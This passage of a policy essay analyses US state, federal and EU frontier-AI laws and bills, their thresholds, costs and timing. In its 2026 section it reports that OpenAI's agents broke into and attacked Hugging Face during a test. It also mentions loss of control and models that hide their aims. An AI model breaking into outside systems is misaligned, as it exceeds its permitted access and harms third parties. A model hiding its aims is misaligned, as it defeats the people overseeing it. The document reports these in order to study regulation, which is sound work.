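A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion of its investors' money but sold nothing would escape the audit, however capable its model. The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws leaves a similar gap. Spending alone would be a better test, because a company that can pay for a very large training run can also pay for an audit.

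### Asking for information first

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported transparency laws before anything stricter. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. He thinks that under Anthropic's own safety policy, fixed requirements of little importance can easily take up 95% of the effort. A detailed law could have had the same fault and would have been harder to change.

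California's SB 53 lets large developers set most of the standard they must meet. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who report concerns. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

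New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the other two laws, and Amodei lists it among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. The European Union goes further, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice suggests how to do this, and developers that use another method must show that it works.

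A transparency law burdens the sceptical developer least. She can choose modest safeguards as long as she describes them honestly and keeps to them. The people her model might endanger get information but no guarantee of protection, and the information may be poor. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would catch a developer that broke its own framework, but if the framework were weak, the audit's value would depend on the government's minimum requirements.

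### Duties that depend on what a model can do

Lawmakers can require developers to test every model above a computing threshold and to add costly safeguards only where the results show a need. Suppose 20 models a year cross the threshold and testing each one costs $5 million, or $100 million in all. The tests show that two models could carry out serious cyberattacks, and their developers spend $50 million each on protection, bringing the total to $200 million. Requiring the same protection for all 20 models would cost $1 billion, most of it spent on models that don't need it.

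This mainly relieves developers of large but harmless models. It also suits the dispute between believers and sceptics, because the expensive duty depends on a test result that both can examine. But it relies heavily on the tests being accurate. If they missed one of the two dangerous models, its developer would release it without protections and with official approval.

The FRONTIER Act uses a broader standard for very large developers. Their safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This puts the break-even calculation into law, and the bill leaves the licensed verifier to choose the disputed probability. A sceptical developer would prefer to hire a verifier who shared her doubts, which might be easy if several held licences. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models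 it had approved turned out to be badly protected, but that might come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Another bill would limit how long a government review can delay a model's release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend the review once by another 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect developers from delays caused by understaffing at the agency, but the public would bear the risk of any dangers the agency had not had time to find.

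### Expiry dates and reviews

Time limits matter more for harsher powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. For both kinds of order, the Secretary would have to state the basis and what the developer must do to have the order lifted. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court.

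The sceptic could therefore contest the reasons for the suspension from the start, and it would end within a few months unless officials made new findings. This arrangement is much less useful against a danger that takes years to establish, such as a model that hides its aims, because officials would have to prove their case again every three months.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president who was slow to appoint officials could prolong it for years without any new evidence of danger, and developers could do little about it.

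Reviews can also weaken a rule that should have been kept. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that mostly requires notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the first version, and that the legislature gave way before any court ruled. Colorado's experience shows that legislators can undo an AI rule within two years, which matters when deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete.

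### What compliance costs, and who pays for the tests

Estimates of compliance costs depend largely on assumptions about what companies already do. A study for the European Commission put the cost of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, at up to 17% of a company's spending on the system. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to estimate a cost of €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers replied that the 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk. Neither the 17% figure nor the €31 billion figure concerns frontier models.

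The thresholds themselves limit the burden of audits and paperwork. A company in the FRONTIER Act's large tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so if audits and paperwork cost it $5 million a year, they would add at most 1.5% to that spending. Delay can cost much more. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a six-week wait costs about $230 million in sales, or 46 times the price of a $5 million test. Transparency laws are cheap mainly because the developer can release the model as soon as it has published its report.

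Exemptions may not fully spare startups. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a startup that adapts someone else's very large open model cannot be sure that it falls outside the law and might need a lawyer to find out. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines reduce this worry by generally treating such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

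Differences between states add to the cost. Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, expects inconsistent rules to burden small businesses most and to drive some services out of certain states. His example was conflicting age-verification laws, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. A startup exempt from SB 53 may still have to review many of the others.

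Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, thinks that rules written only for frontier companies let incumbents shape the rules and then shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said that the audits in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Both objections apply best to a company about to grow past a threshold, since a ten-person firm that sells an AI product will probably never be audited.

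Public money can reduce such a company's costs without exempting it from the rules. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine the models at taxpayers' expense, and the developer would pay only for its own preparation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would pay for the audit, though neither it nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. This approach fits Risk-Initiator Pays better, but public testing makes it easier to trust the tester. Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler, also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

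A test protects people only if someone acts on the results, no matter who pays for it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she also co-wrote a paper warning that the industry could capture outside testing schemes and use them to keep out competitors.

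### Whether to learn before acting

The precaution discussed earlier costs $2 billion a year and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth $10 billion a year if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1%, and $0.1 billion if it is 0.01%. If lawmakers think the two probabilities are equally likely, acting at once brings an expected net gain of $3.05 billion a year, the average of an $8 billion gain and a $1.9 billion loss.

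Suppose research will reveal the true probability within a year. Lawmakers who wait gain nothing in the first year. After that, they act only if the probability is 1%, so their average gain is half of $8 billion, or $4 billion a year. The table compares the totals for three policies, in billions of dollars.

| Years | Impose a permanent rule now | Wait a year, then act only if the risk is high | Impose a rule now, repeal it after a year if the risk is low |
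|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 12.20 | 12.00 | 15.05 |
| 5 | 15.25 | 16.00 | 19.05 |
| 10 | 30.50 | 36.00 | 39.05 |

Waiting is better over five years or more if lawmakers cannot repeal the rule, because it avoids the chance of paying for a useless precaution forever. If they can repeal it, acting while they learn is always better by $3.05 billion, the value of the first year's protection.

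Real rules fall between these cases. The temporary warning label on saccharin lasted more than two decades. If lawmakers had only an even chance of ever repealing an unnecessary rule, waiting would still be better, but only over eight years or more. If research took three years to settle the question, waiting would be better than the permanent rule only over 13 years or more.

A cheap rule that produces evidence can be a good compromise when a strict one would be hard to repeal. If a transparency law cost $0.1 billion in the first year and made the research possible, the five-year total would be $15.9 billion, compared with $15.25 billion for a permanent strict rule and $19.05 billion for a strict rule that lawmakers would reliably repeal. Amodei's preference for starting lightly therefore makes most sense if bad rules tend to be hard to repeal.

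The example ignores discounting and the expense of setting up and removing a rule, and it assumes that a year of research gives a certain answer. Its most serious simplification is to treat a catastrophe as a sum of money. Waiting raises the chance of catastrophe in the first year by about 1 in 2,000 on average. If the catastrophe happens, a better decision the following year can't undo it, and there may be no survivors. If a society counted each dollar lost in a catastrophe as three, as in an earlier example, waiting would be better than even a permanent rule only over a period of 17 years or more.

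### When the evidence depends on the rule

Waiting also fails if nobody does the research in the meantime. In the example, waiting without research is worth nothing in any year. Stephen Casper and two colleagues raised this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that good policy needs evidence, but argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because developers hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what might count against them. If lawmakers refuse to require disclosure until someone has shown a danger, the danger may stay hidden.

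Casper and his colleagues point out that industries have delayed regulation before by demanding evidence, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks, and list 15 goals for doing so. Their argument answers sceptics who object to every rule because the science is unsettled. It does not justify a strict rule, and it fits fairly well with the transparency and incident reporting that Narayanan and Kapoor support.

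A complete halt would give researchers time to study existing models, but they would learn less about how more capable ones behave. Someone who thinks the next model might escape control will accept that loss, because building the model to study it could cause the catastrophe.

Waiting can also make a precaution more expensive, as in the Collingridge dilemma (David Collingridge, *The Social Control of Technology*, 1980). Suppose that after a year's wait the $2 billion precaution costs $4 billion a year, because businesses have built products around the unprotected models. Waiting is then worth half of $6 billion, or $3 billion a year, and never catches up with a permanent rule worth $3.05 billion.

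Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For AI regulation, this favours rules with an expiry date over permanent ones. It also favours keeping a model on the developer's computers over releasing its weights, at least until testers know what it can do.

### How the proposals hardened in 2026

Strict rules had been proposed before 2026. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to LegiPlex's summary. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before they went on sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. Developers had also asked for strict rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. In 2026 Anthropic,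 which had concentrated on transparency laws, began to ask for binding tests, and members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. In a June essay, Amodei welcomed the order as a small step, but he wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk, subject to rules to prevent political favouritism. He compared this with how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

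Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld in April because of its skill at finding software flaws. The model was good evidence of a cyber danger, but he relied on a forecast for biological weapons and loss of control, writing that those risks might soon follow. He also said governments should not yet regulate AI as they do nuclear materials, because it was too early to know what rules that would require.

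Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft the same week. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks gathering comments and narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Capitol Releases. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. One of the sponsors, the Republican Erin Houchin, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Such an incident directly supports mandatory reporting, but it provides less evidence about whether verifiers could have prevented the break-in.

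In September, Sanders and Casar went much further with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also impose a temporary pause on other advanced AI, starting at 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the pause would affect considerably more developers.

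Sanders, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that a system smarter than people could act outside their control. Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. People who build these systems know them well, but their views are still personal judgements of the kind that sceptics reject. The ban also has a practical weakness, because regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes. Someone could plausibly argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

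By the end of November Amodei had moved part of the way towards these critics. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. His June proposal dealt mainly with releases, but in his November outline for legislation he also wanted developers to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and he wanted the government to be able to block both, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). An incident that summer supports this change, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

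The outline would turn several of Anthropic's voluntary measures into law, including giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees and waiting before using a new model to help build its successor. Under the last principle, described most fully in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), models that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and officials could stop the training or release of any that did not. Amodei argued that the rules should be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well.

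Amodei also asked that federal law be a floor, so that states could go further in most areas, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He opposed letting companies use compliance as a defence in court. thezvi agreed on both points but doubted that the required tests and audits would actually constrain companies. Le Pogam made the opposite kind of criticism, complaining that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but said nothing about the officials who would be able to switch it off. The June essay did call for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and the November one called for a defined administrative process, but neither explained in detail how these would work.

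Trahan had already proposed on 19 November that the FRONTIER Act override only weaker state laws, which would bring it closer to a minimum standard. Her revision would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues.

A floor gives developers less relief than a single national standard, because they still have to follow the strictest state's law, but it lets lawmakers learn from the different laws states try. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and, speaking of a three-year freeze on their laws, said three years is "a lifetime in AI". Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter, which may be unclear when a law requires faster incident reports but no audits.

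### Where the laws and bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. The table shows where things stood in early December.

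| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A related frontier safety law | Passed in 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Documentation for most models; evaluation and risk reduction for the most capable | In force since August 2025 |
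| FRONTIER Act | Audits, licensed verifiers, temporary emergency orders | In House committees; under revision |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | In House committees since November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | In House and Senate committees |
| Amodei's five principles | Testing, evaluators, a waiting period and power to block training | An outline, not a bill |

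Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, as Sanders has said he will. Other members plan new bills, including one from Representative Ted Lieu that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and one from Representative Ro Khanna that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce the transparency bill that the White House opposed.
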